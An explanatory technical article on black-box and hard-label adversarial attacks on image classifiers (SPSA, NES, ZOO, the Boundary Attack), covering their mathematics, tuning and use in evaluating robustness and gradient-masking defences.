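# Zeroth-order and hard-label attacks on classifiers: SPSA, RayS, and why they fail against redundant defences

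## What a black-box robustness test is and what it can observe

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary pictures may still fail on pictures altered to fool it. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep returning the right label when such alterations are small. A robustness test measures this by attacking the classifier and counting how often the attack succeeds. In a black-box test, the attacker can send inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see the network's weights or compute its gradients. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) and RayS (ray searching) are two attacks for this setting. They need different information from the classifier, and interpreting their results correctly requires knowing what each one needs.

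### Adversarial examples, and how small is small

An adversarial example is an input changed within a small allowed bound so that the classifier mislabels it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a barely visible change to a picture could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

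*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a famous example. The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues then added faint noise that changed no value by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network now answered "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference. Research on this weakness continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye but get different labels.

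Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain how such tiny changes can matter. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m, then shifting each value by ε in the direction that raises the sum will increase it by εmn. No single value changes by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and pictures have thousands of them.

Researchers mostly use two distances to define a "small" change to a picture. The L-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest change to any one coordinate. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, each picture has D = 3,072 coordinates (a red, a green and a blue value per pixel), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The usual L-infinity bound on these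 pictures is 8/255, which many papers round to 0.031. This bound lets every coordinate change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, and all may change at once. A common L2 bound on the same pictures is 0.5.

The L-infinity bound of 8/255 and the L2 bound of 0.5 allow very different changes to an image. Moving all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 bound. An attacker limited only by the L2 bound could move a single coordinate by half its range, which the L-infinity bound forbids. A robustness figure is therefore meaningful only when the norm and bound are stated.

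Neither norm matches the limits a real adversary would respect. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes this but defends the bounds as well-defined test conditions, because a classifier that fails within them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. A classifier that passes may still fail against realistic attacks.

### Three levels of access

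What the attacker learns from the classifier varies greatly with the level of access. A query consists of sending one input and receiving one answer.

With gradient access, usually called white-box access, the attacker has the model itself. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the loss (a number that measures how wrong the answer is) and its derivative with respect to every input coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker gets 3,072 derivatives, one for each colour value, and can use them to determine which direction to change each value to increase the loss.

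With score access, each query returns the classifier's score for every class, which means ten numbers on CIFAR-10. The scores may be probabilities or logits, the raw values that the network converts into probabilities. The attacker no longer learns which direction to change the image in, but can test whether a particular change helped. For example, a small change that lowers the correct class's score from 0.90 to 0.89 is useful to the attacker even if the predicted label stays the same. Estimating the full gradient one coordinate at a time would take at least 3,073 queries per step.

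With label access, a query returns only the predicted class, so the attacker can't see the drop from 0.90 to 0.89. Chen and Gu (2020) point out in *RayS* that the attacker can find informative clues only around the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. Anywhere else, a small step leaves the label unchanged.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) includes an intermediate case in which the attacker receives only the top label and its probability.

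Chen and Gu use "black-box" only for attacks with access to class scores, and treat "hard-label" as a separate category. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, uses "black-box" for both and calls them score-based and decision-based. The broader usage is more convenient. It covers both score-based attacks, which use the class scores, and hard-label attacks, which use only the predicted class.

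### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 350 of those. The robust accuracy is 55%. If adversarial examples exist within the bound for 600 of the 900, the true robustness is 30%, and the test has overstated it by 25 points.

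If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, any error in its measured robustness is an overestimate. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by measuring the distance and sending one query, but a failed attack does not show whether an adversarial example exists. An attack that is weak, badly tuned or silently crashing will therefore raise the reported robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack produces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it requires showing that no attack can work.

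A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists around each input counted as robust. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, note that such proofs are still hard to get for larger networks or larger changes to the input. Most evaluations therefore rely on attacks, which give only an upper bound. When both bounds are available, they can be close. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, cite a proven lower bound of 93.32% and measured 93.96% under their own attacks.

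### The standard gradient attack and the standard suite

Random trials can't replace a directed search, because they are likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, as in an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

The standard directed search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the default. It starts at the original picture or at a random point within the bound, and repeats one update:

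$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here L is the loss for the correct label y. The attack computes the gradient, moves every coordinate by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which moves any coordinate outside the bound back within it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made by PGD, a method called adversarial training. The network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks.

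The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained that way and badly for many others. Croce and Hein blamed two habits, a fixed step size and the near-universal use of cross-entropy loss, and built AutoAttack to remove the need for tuning. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when someone rescales the scores;
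- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a score-based random search with 5,000 queries per picture.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Across 49 deterministic models from published defences, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap was more than ten points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second, so a test using only the first would have made the model look robust.

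AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defence models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known value.

### Why test without gradients at all

People who own a model often test it with SPSA or RayS, even though full access lets them do everything a black-box attacker can and more. They do so because of gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them.

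A classifier can block gradient-based attacks by accident. Multiplying all of its logits by a large constant changes none of its decisions, so every adversarial example still works. But the probability of the winning class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published defence with nearly this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under their full suite of attacks, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

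*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gave an early demonstration that a classifier can remain vulnerable when its gradients are hidden. The attackers saw only the labels the target returned. They trained a substitute network to imitate the target, computed gradients on the substitute, and sent the resulting images to the target. Against one digit classifier with a weak form of adversarial training, a direct gradient attack succeeded 10.12% of the time, while the attack through the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. When the classifier was trained against larger changes, both rates fell to around 1% at the same attack size, so using the substitute gave almost no advantage.

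A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the five warning signs of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case, so a model that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

One CIFAR-10 defence, Adversarial Interpolation Training, shows both the value and the limits of the comparison. Chen and Gu measured 75.3% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 46.9% under RayS, which uses far less information. The PGD figure was therefore much too high, but so was the RayS figure. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 36.45%, and nearly all of that drop came from a gradient attack with a better loss, so the gradients were usable. The RayS result had revealed a problem with the PGD test but hadn't identified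 its cause.

On a network without this problem, PGD is instead the stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues measured an adversarially trained model's accuracy at 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

### Which attack needs what

People use SPSA and RayS in the same situation, but the two attacks work differently. SPSA estimates a gradient from differences in score along random directions, so it needs scores. RayS needs only labels and estimates no gradient; it searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. A third family, which includes OPT, Sign-OPT and HSJA, estimates gradients from labels.

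| | Estimates a gradient | Estimates no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Needs scores | SPSA | Square Attack |
| Needs only labels | OPT, Sign-OPT, HSJA | RayS |

A zeroth-order estimate approximates a gradient from function values alone, so the term fits the middle column but not the right-hand one. If SPSA is given only labels, the differences it computes will be zero almost everywhere, and a failure to find an adversarial example would reflect the wrong choice of attack. RayS doesn't estimate gradients, so a noisy gradient estimate cannot explain its failure to find one.

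### Redundant defences and the evaluator's question

Some defences make all of these attacks harder to interpret. Suppose five classifiers vote on each picture and the majority label is the answer. An attacker who fools one or two of them has made progress, but the reported label does not change. "Redundant defence" is a convenient term, not an established category in the literature, for a defence in which several components evaluate the same input and a wrong answer requires several of them to fail together. A system that averages its members' scores does not qualify if one very confident member can change the result alone.

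A redundant defence may well be more robust than its parts, or it may just be harder to search, because a probe (a small trial step an attacker makes to learn something) more often returns no information. From outside, both cases can produce the same report: thousands of queries, no adversarial example and high robust accuracy. To help tell whether the model is robust or the search failed, Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if there had been any.

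## Estimating a gradient from random directions when scores are visible

An attacker who sees scores can query the classifier with one colour value slightly raised, then with it lowered by the same amount. The difference between the two scores gives an estimate of how fast the score changes with that value. Doing this for every colour value gives an estimate of the whole gradient, and the attacker can then run PGD much as if the network's weights were available. But a picture has thousands of colour values, and each one takes two queries. SPSA instead changes all the values at once in random directions, which gives a much rougher estimate from far fewer queries.

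### One coordinate at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on the one-coordinate measurement, which mathematicians call a finite difference:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here f is the loss, h is a small number, and e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each coordinate requires two queries, so a full gradient requires 2D queries, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 coordinates, so one gradient would require 536,406 queries. PGD uses a new gradient at every step.

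ZOO therefore estimates the slope along only one coordinate or a small batch at a time, changes those coordinates and moves on to others. For large pictures, Chen and colleagues also searched for a change described by fewer coordinates than the picture has, and updated the most important pixels first. They reported results comparable to those of a leading white-box attack, so finite differences work when the attacker can make enough queries.

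### SPSA step by step

The alternative came from engineering. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) proposed it for minimising a function that can only be measured with noise. One early application was timing traffic lights across a road network, where testing one light at a time would have taken years. Uesato and colleagues later used the method to attack classifiers. One round goes as follows.

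1. Choose a loss. Uesato and colleagues used the margin, f(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), where z_y is the logit of the correct class and the maximum runs over all other classes. The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. If the classifier returns ordinary softmax probabilities instead of logits, the difference of their logarithms gives the same number.
2. Draw n random vectors v_1, …, v_n. Each has D entries, and a coin flip makes each entry +1 or −1.
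3. For each vector, query the classifier at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is the probe size. Every colour value moves by δ in both probes.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first and divide by 2δ. This number is the slope of the loss along v. Multiply v by it.
5. Average the n results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x+\delta v_i) - f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\; v_i$$

6. Step against the estimate, to x − αĝ, where α is the step size.
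7. Project the result back into the allowed bound, as PGD does, and keep every colour value in its valid range.

Each round uses 2n queries, regardless of image size. Uesato and colleagues started from a random point within the bound and ran at most 100 rounds, stopping early if the margin fell below −5. In step 6 they used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each coordinate's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. When only labels are visible, each probe gives at most one bit, so the gradient has to be estimated differently.

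It may seem odd that one number, the slope along v, can say anything about thousands of coordinates. A single probe says very little, but the errors cancel over many. Suppose a loss has three coordinates and its gradient is (3, 1, −2). There are eight possible vectors of plus and minus ones, and since v and −v give the same estimate, four cases cover everything:

| Direction v | Slope along v | Estimate |
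|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 6 | (6, 6, −6) |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 4 | (4, −4, −4) |
| Average | | (3, 1, −2) |

None of the four estimates is right, and one of them is empty. Their average is exactly the gradient.

### The Gaussian version

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a close relative of SPSA that draws each entry of v from a normal distribution instead of flipping a coin. NES is derived differently, from how the average loss over a cloud of random points around x changes when the cloud moves. But because the attack probes in opposite pairs, this gives the formula above with a different v. The attacker then uses the sign of the estimate in an ordinary PGD step.

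Descriptions of SPSA often include a warning against normally distributed entries. In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, Spall (1998) excludes normal and uniform entries because his formula divides by each entry of v, and a normal variable is often close enough to zero to make the quotient very large. NES multiplies by the entry instead, so it avoids this problem. For entries of +1 and −1, dividing and multiplying give the same result. Choosing between +1 and −1 by coin flip is the best option in theory for very long runs, but in *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, Cao (2014) warns that this may not hold for short ones.

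In practice the choice hardly matters. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network, a ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy on clean pictures, with SPSA, NES and a version of ZOO. Each attack ran for up to 300 steps on 100 pictures with an L-infinity bound of 2/255. The network kept the following accuracy:

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
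| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The ZOO column is somewhat unfair to ZOO, because Uesato and colleagues left out its importance sampling and its reduction of the search space. The network in the first row has no defence, yet it appeared 29% robust when attacked by SPSA with 256 estimates per step.

### Why the average points the right way

Suppose the loss is locally linear, meaning that over the distance of a probe it behaves like a flat slope with gradient g. Then f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) equals 2δ times g·v, the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of v. The estimate from one direction is therefore (g·v)v, and its j-th entry is

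$$(g \cdot v)\,v_j = g_j v_j^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} g_k v_k v_j$$

Since v_j is +1 or −1, its square is 1 and the first term is exactly the entry the attacker wants. Each product v_k v_j in the second term is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the sum averages to zero and the estimate is right on average, or unbiased. *Towards Gradient Free and Projection Free Stochastic Optimization* (2018) gives the general condition that the entries of v must be uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. Normal entries with unit variance also meet it.

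The attacker probes on both sides because the loss is curved. Curvature changes f(x + δv) and f(x − δv) by the same amount to leading order, so it cancels in the difference. According to Spall, the remaining bias is proportional to δ², so halving δ cuts it to a quarter.

### How well one estimate lines up with the gradient

An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate. The second term above adds contributions from the other 3,071 entries to each entry of a CIFAR-10 gradient estimate, and together they are usually far larger than the entry the attacker wants. The natural measure of this error is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

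Two averages give the cosine. The first is the part of the estimate that lies along the gradient. Since g·ĝ is the average of (g·v_i)² over the n directions, its expected value is ‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The second is the squared length of ĝ. Multiplying out the sum gives n terms in which a direction meets itself and n(n − 1) terms in which two different directions meet. The first kind contributes D‖g‖² each on average, because every v has squared length exactly D. The second kind contributes ‖g‖² each. Dividing the total by n² gives

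$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{n + D - 1}{n}\,\|g\|^2$$

and so

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n + D - 1}}$$

*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) finds the same dependence on dimension, calculating the variance of a one-direction estimate as (D − 1)‖g‖². This calculation already assumes an exact slope along v, so measuring the slope more accurately would not remove the dependence on D. If the entries of v are drawn from a normal distribution, the D − 1 in the cosine becomes D + 1, so the SPSA and NES columns above are almost identical.

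For a CIFAR-10 picture, with D = 3,072, the formula gives:

| Directions n | Queries | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 |

The formula is a ratio of averages and becomes accurate as n grows. For a single direction, it gives the root-mean-square cosine, and the typical cosine is about a fifth lower.

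With 6,144 queries, measuring each coordinate separately would give the exact gradient, but averaging over random directions reaches a cosine of only 0.71. The loss comes from the averaging, since an attacker who kept all 3,072 slopes could recover g exactly by solving a system of linear equations, provided the directions are independent. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compares NES with this approach, known as least squares. It proves that when n is much smaller than D, the two give almost the same alignment, and least squares is the best possible method if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. At n = 100 the cosines are 0.178 for averaging and 0.180 for least squares, so an attacker with few queries gains little by processing the same random measurements differently.

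### Why a poorly aligned step still makes progress

A cosine of 0.18 means that the step is 80 degrees away from the best direction. It still goes downhill. For a locally linear loss, g·ĝ is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so a plain step against ĝ never raises the margin, however few directions went into it. The rest of the step goes sideways, at right angles to the gradient, where the loss is flat to first order. (Taking signs, using Adam or projecting can break this guarantee for a particular step, though progress remains likely on average.)

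Under an L-infinity bound, a sign step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and an attack can succeed even when many of the signs are wrong. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They took the true gradient, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and gave the others random signs, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. Moving every coordinate by 0.05 in one step then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures. In a similar experiment, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, kept the signs of the 30% of coordinates with the largest slopes. The misclassification rate was about 70% for networks trained on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. All these networks were easy to attack, and a robust network would require more correct signs.

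Suppose all the entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same size. Then 100 random directions, at two queries each, get about 57% of the signs right, and a sign step gains 14% of what a perfect one would. Using the same 200 queries on individual coordinates gives 100 correct signs and no information about the other 2,972, for a gain of 3%. Random directions stay ahead until n reaches a little over half of D. This probably partly explains why ZOO lagged in the comparison by Uesato and colleagues, since an L-infinity bound lets every coordinate move at once and a coordinate method leaves most of them unchanged.

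Taking many steps helps even more, because the errors in different steps are independent and partly cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed constant, T plain steps with n directions each would add up to one step with nT directions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes an attack on Inception-v3 that used 50 queries per step, or 25 opposite pairs, which by the formula gives a cosine of about 0.01. The attack still made the network return a randomly chosen wrong class for 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. With a constant gradient, the combined cosine over 231 steps would have been about 0.15. The gradient does change direction during such attacks, but slowly. Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps.

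When the loss is curved, the part of a step perpendicular to the true gradient reduces progress, so the attacker must take shorter steps. In the worst case, where the loss curves equally in every direction, progress per step is proportional to the square of the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, this is about 3% of the progress of an exact gradient step.

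Spall claims, much more optimistically, that SPSA reaches the same accuracy as one-at-a-time differences in the same number of steps, with 1/D as many measurements. In his example, a neural network with 412 adjustable weights controlled a wastewater plant. After the first few of 80 steps, the two methods performed about equally well, although SPSA used 160 measurements in total and one-at-a-time differences used 65,920. But his theorem concerns very long runs, and he notes that SPSA compares best with other methods when measurements are noisy. A classifier that returns exact scores is a less favourable case, so SPSA may not reduce the number of measurements as much there.

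Ilyas and colleagues also tested NES on an ordinary Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. It found no adversarial example for 22.2% of the pictures under an L-infinity bound, and for 34.4% under an L2 bound. They then added two kinds of prior knowledge about the gradient. The first was the estimate from the previous step. The second was that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so one probe can serve a whole tile of pixels. The failure rates fell to 4.6% and 15.5%, with fewer queries on average, so most of the pictures on which NES had failed under the L-infinity bound were in fact vulnerable.

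### Probe size, number of directions and step size

As Ilyas and colleagues note, a smaller probe size δ brings the measured slope closer to the true one but makes it more sensitive to rounding and noise. With a small δ, a classifier that reports probabilities to three decimals may return the same number for both probes. Random directions make this less likely. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the two scores is typically about 55 times (√3,072) as large when all 3,072 values move in a random direction as when a single coordinate moves at the same δ.

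Moving all the pixels together also puts the probes further from the current picture than δ suggests. With δ = 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, each of the two probes is at an L2 distance of 0.55, which exceeds the whole L2 bound of 0.5. Probes may leave the bound, since only the final picture has to respect it, but slopes measured outside may not describe the loss inside. A long probe can be useful if the loss surface is rough at small scale, because it measures the overall trend. Published values of δ differ a good deal, with Uesato and colleagues using 0.01 and the NES attack using 0.001. Anyone reusing these values has to check the pixel scale, because 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps on a 0-to-1 scale but a hundredth of one step on a 0-to-255 scale.

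For a fixed number of queries, using more directions per step gives better steps but fewer of them. Uesato and colleagues found that large batches take longer to produce their first adversarial examples but eventually find them more reliably. They settled on 8,192 directions because they wanted a strong attack and were not trying to save queries. That means 16,384 queries per step, more than twice as many as a full set of coordinate differences needs on CIFAR-10. Coordinate differences would be the better choice for a smooth loss with exact scores. The reasons to use 8,192 random directions instead are that they give a larger signal and that the loss surface may not be smooth. If the scores are noisy, *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) shows that trying new directions helps more than repeating queries at the old points, because new directions average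 out both the score noise and the error from choosing directions at random.

For a plain step, the right step size α depends on the number of directions n, because the estimate is longer than the true gradient by a factor of √((n + D − 1)/n), which is 5.6 for 100 directions on CIFAR-10. An α chosen for the true gradient will therefore overshoot. Sign steps and Adam remove this dependence by fixing how far each coordinate moves. With a sign step of 0.01 and a bound of 8/255, a coordinate can reach the edge in four steps, so the remaining steps mostly correct earlier mistakes. Spall's convergence theorem assumes a smooth loss and requires δ and α to shrink towards zero at rates neither too fast nor too slow. It does not cover attacks that keep δ fixed, and a long run does not prove that SPSA has found the worst case.

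Plotting the margin against the number of queries, for a few individual pictures, exposes most bad choices:

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Probe size δ | Many differences are exactly zero, or doubling δ gives an unrelated slope along the same direction | Halving δ changes the slopes a great deal, and steps that should lower the margin fail to |
| Directions n | The margin wanders, and runs with different random seeds fool the classifier on different pictures | The margin falls smoothly, but the queries run out after a few steps |
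| Step size α | The margin is still falling at the last step, and the picture is well inside the bound | Coordinates jump between opposite edges of the bound, and the margin swings up and down |

If the differences stay at zero for every reasonable probe size δ, the score surface is probably flat around the picture.

### What SPSA broke in 2018

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA where gradients were missing or useless, including against a defence that compresses each ImageNet picture as a JPEG before classifying it. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, which leaves ordinary PGD without a usable gradient. The earlier evaluation avoided this by attacking the undefended network and sending the resulting pictures to the defended one. In Uesato and colleagues' version, with a bound of 2/255, accuracy under that attack was 15%. SPSA,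 which treats compression and network as a single function and uses probes long enough to cross the rounding steps, reduced accuracy to 0%.

The second target, PixelDefend, cleans each CIFAR-10 picture before classification by moving it towards pictures that a generative model considers likely. The cleaning is a long optimisation, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. With a bound of 8/255, accuracy was 75% on adversarial pictures transferred from the undefended network and about 10% under SPSA. Each query took so much computation that Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 pictures, so sampling error alone means the accuracy under SPSA could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 18%. They also suspected that a longer attack would find more adversarial examples.

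In the same paper, Uesato and colleagues broke other defences without SPSA. One, which had won a defence competition, cleaned pictures with a trained neural network. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 0% when they ran PGD through the cleaner and the classifier together. Another resized and padded each picture at random. Gradient descent on the average loss over many random draws cut its accuracy from 36% to about 1%. Both defences had usable gradients, but earlier tests had failed to exploit them.

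Uesato and colleagues also compared the two attacks' final margins image by image on the adversarially trained network, where SPSA had done slightly worse than PGD. The margins were similar for almost all images, which is useful evidence that a rough surface was not giving PGD misleading gradients. Later work adopted SPSA for this kind of check. For example, *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski et al., 2019) used it to examine whether the robustness of a new ImageNet architecture came from obscured gradients.

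### Comparing SPSA with a known optimum

The best possible perturbation for a real classifier is unknown, so nobody can say how far SPSA falls short of it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built toy networks for which the best perturbation is known. Each network compresses the evidence for k classes into a narrow layer of m numbers, then recovers the classes from that layer. When m is smaller than k, the internal directions for different classes must overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlap. Because the networks are linear, a short calculation gives the L2 perturbation that most increases one class's score relative to another's.

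The cosines between that optimum and the perturbations that each attack found were:

| Attack | 30 classes, 10 numbers | 90 classes, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| SPSA | 0.86 | 0.79 |

These cosines are for finished perturbations, built up over many steps, so they can be far higher than the cosine for a single gradient estimate. In a linear network, the cosine is the fraction of the greatest possible gain at a given perturbation length that the attack achieves. At 0.79, SPSA needs a perturbation about 27% longer than the optimal one to change the scores by the same amount. If the best perturbation within a bound is only just enough to make the network misclassify an input, SPSA would fail on that input at the same bound.

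SPSA's cosine fell as the networks grew and PGD's did not, as we would expect if dimension is the cause. But two sizes of toy network are weak evidence for a trend, and Stevinson and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. Running SPSA with more directions should also narrow the gap, since nothing in a linear network obscures the gradient.

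## Estimating a gradient when only the label is visible

SPSA estimates the gradient from the difference between the scores of two opposite probes. If the classifier returns only a label, the two labels are nearly always the same, and the estimated gradient is zero. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers found several ways around this, all of which start with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, usually a badly distorted one, and reduce the distortion while keeping the label wrong.

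### Where a label carries information

Let φ(x′) be +1 if the classifier mislabels the picture x′ and −1 if it labels it correctly. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) explains that a loss built from labels is a step function. It is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps.

SPSA's probes rarely cross the decision boundary, where the label changes. For example, a CIFAR-10 image might lie at an L2 distance of 0.1 from a flat stretch of boundary, and SPSA might probe it by moving each of its 3,072 values up or down at random by 0.01. Each probe travels 0.55 in total, more than five times the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. The component towards the boundary is typically only 0.01, so the chance that a probe crosses is around 1 in 10²³. Even at a distance of 0.03, only about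 one pair of probes in 370 would return two different labels.

For a picture exactly on the boundary, almost every pair of probes returns two different labels, which show which side of the boundary the probe direction leads to. The attacker can use these answers to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The margin that SPSA tries to lower is zero all along the boundary, so the margin's gradient there points along the normal.

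Because these attacks hold a misclassified picture from the start, they return a distance, whereas PGD and SPSA return a success or a failure. The tester counts a picture as broken if that distance is within the bound. An attack that stops too early returns too large a distance, which raises the measured robust accuracy.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presented the first hard-label attack that worked on large ImageNet networks without a substitute model. The attack is a random walk that starts by drawing random noise until the classifier mislabels it, and then repeats two moves. It first steps in a random direction while staying at the same distance from the original picture. If the new picture is still misclassified, it takes a small step towards the original and queries again. The attack discards any move that makes the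 label correct.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of random sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attack shortens them. If half or more do, it lengthens them. It also adjusts the inward step size according to how often inward steps succeed, and has converged when that size approaches zero.

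On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack found adversarial images closer to the originals than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong white-box method, though DeepFool, another white-box method, did slightly better. The Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Its advantage over Carlini–Wagner also depended on that attack's default settings. When Cheng and colleagues tuned Carlini–Wagner for each picture, it reached an average L2 distance of 0.10 on CIFAR-10, against 0.15 for the Boundary Attack after 220,000 queries.

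Brendel and colleagues' random walk showed that labels are enough to get past gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a training method that masks gradients, made a simple gradient attack fail completely. On a distilled CIFAR-10 network, the walk still found misclassified images, and they were only about 1.5 times as far from the originals as those it found on an ordinary network.

The walk uses most of its queries on moves it then discards. A rejected step shows that a direction leads back to the correct label, but the walk doesn't use that information to choose later steps.

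### Counting the labels of noisy copies

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* converts labels into a score so that NES can still be used. For each point NES needs to evaluate, the attacker queries 50 copies with slight random noise added and counts how many the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class. This count is 0 or 50 deep inside either class, but it changes gradually near the boundary, where NES can estimate a slope from the differences between counts.

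The noise changes each colour value by at most 0.001, which moves a copy only about 0.0006 towards or away from the boundary. The count is therefore useful only within roughly 0.002 of the boundary. To stay that close, the attack starts from a picture of the target class and shrinks the allowed distance to the original step by step while keeping the target label.

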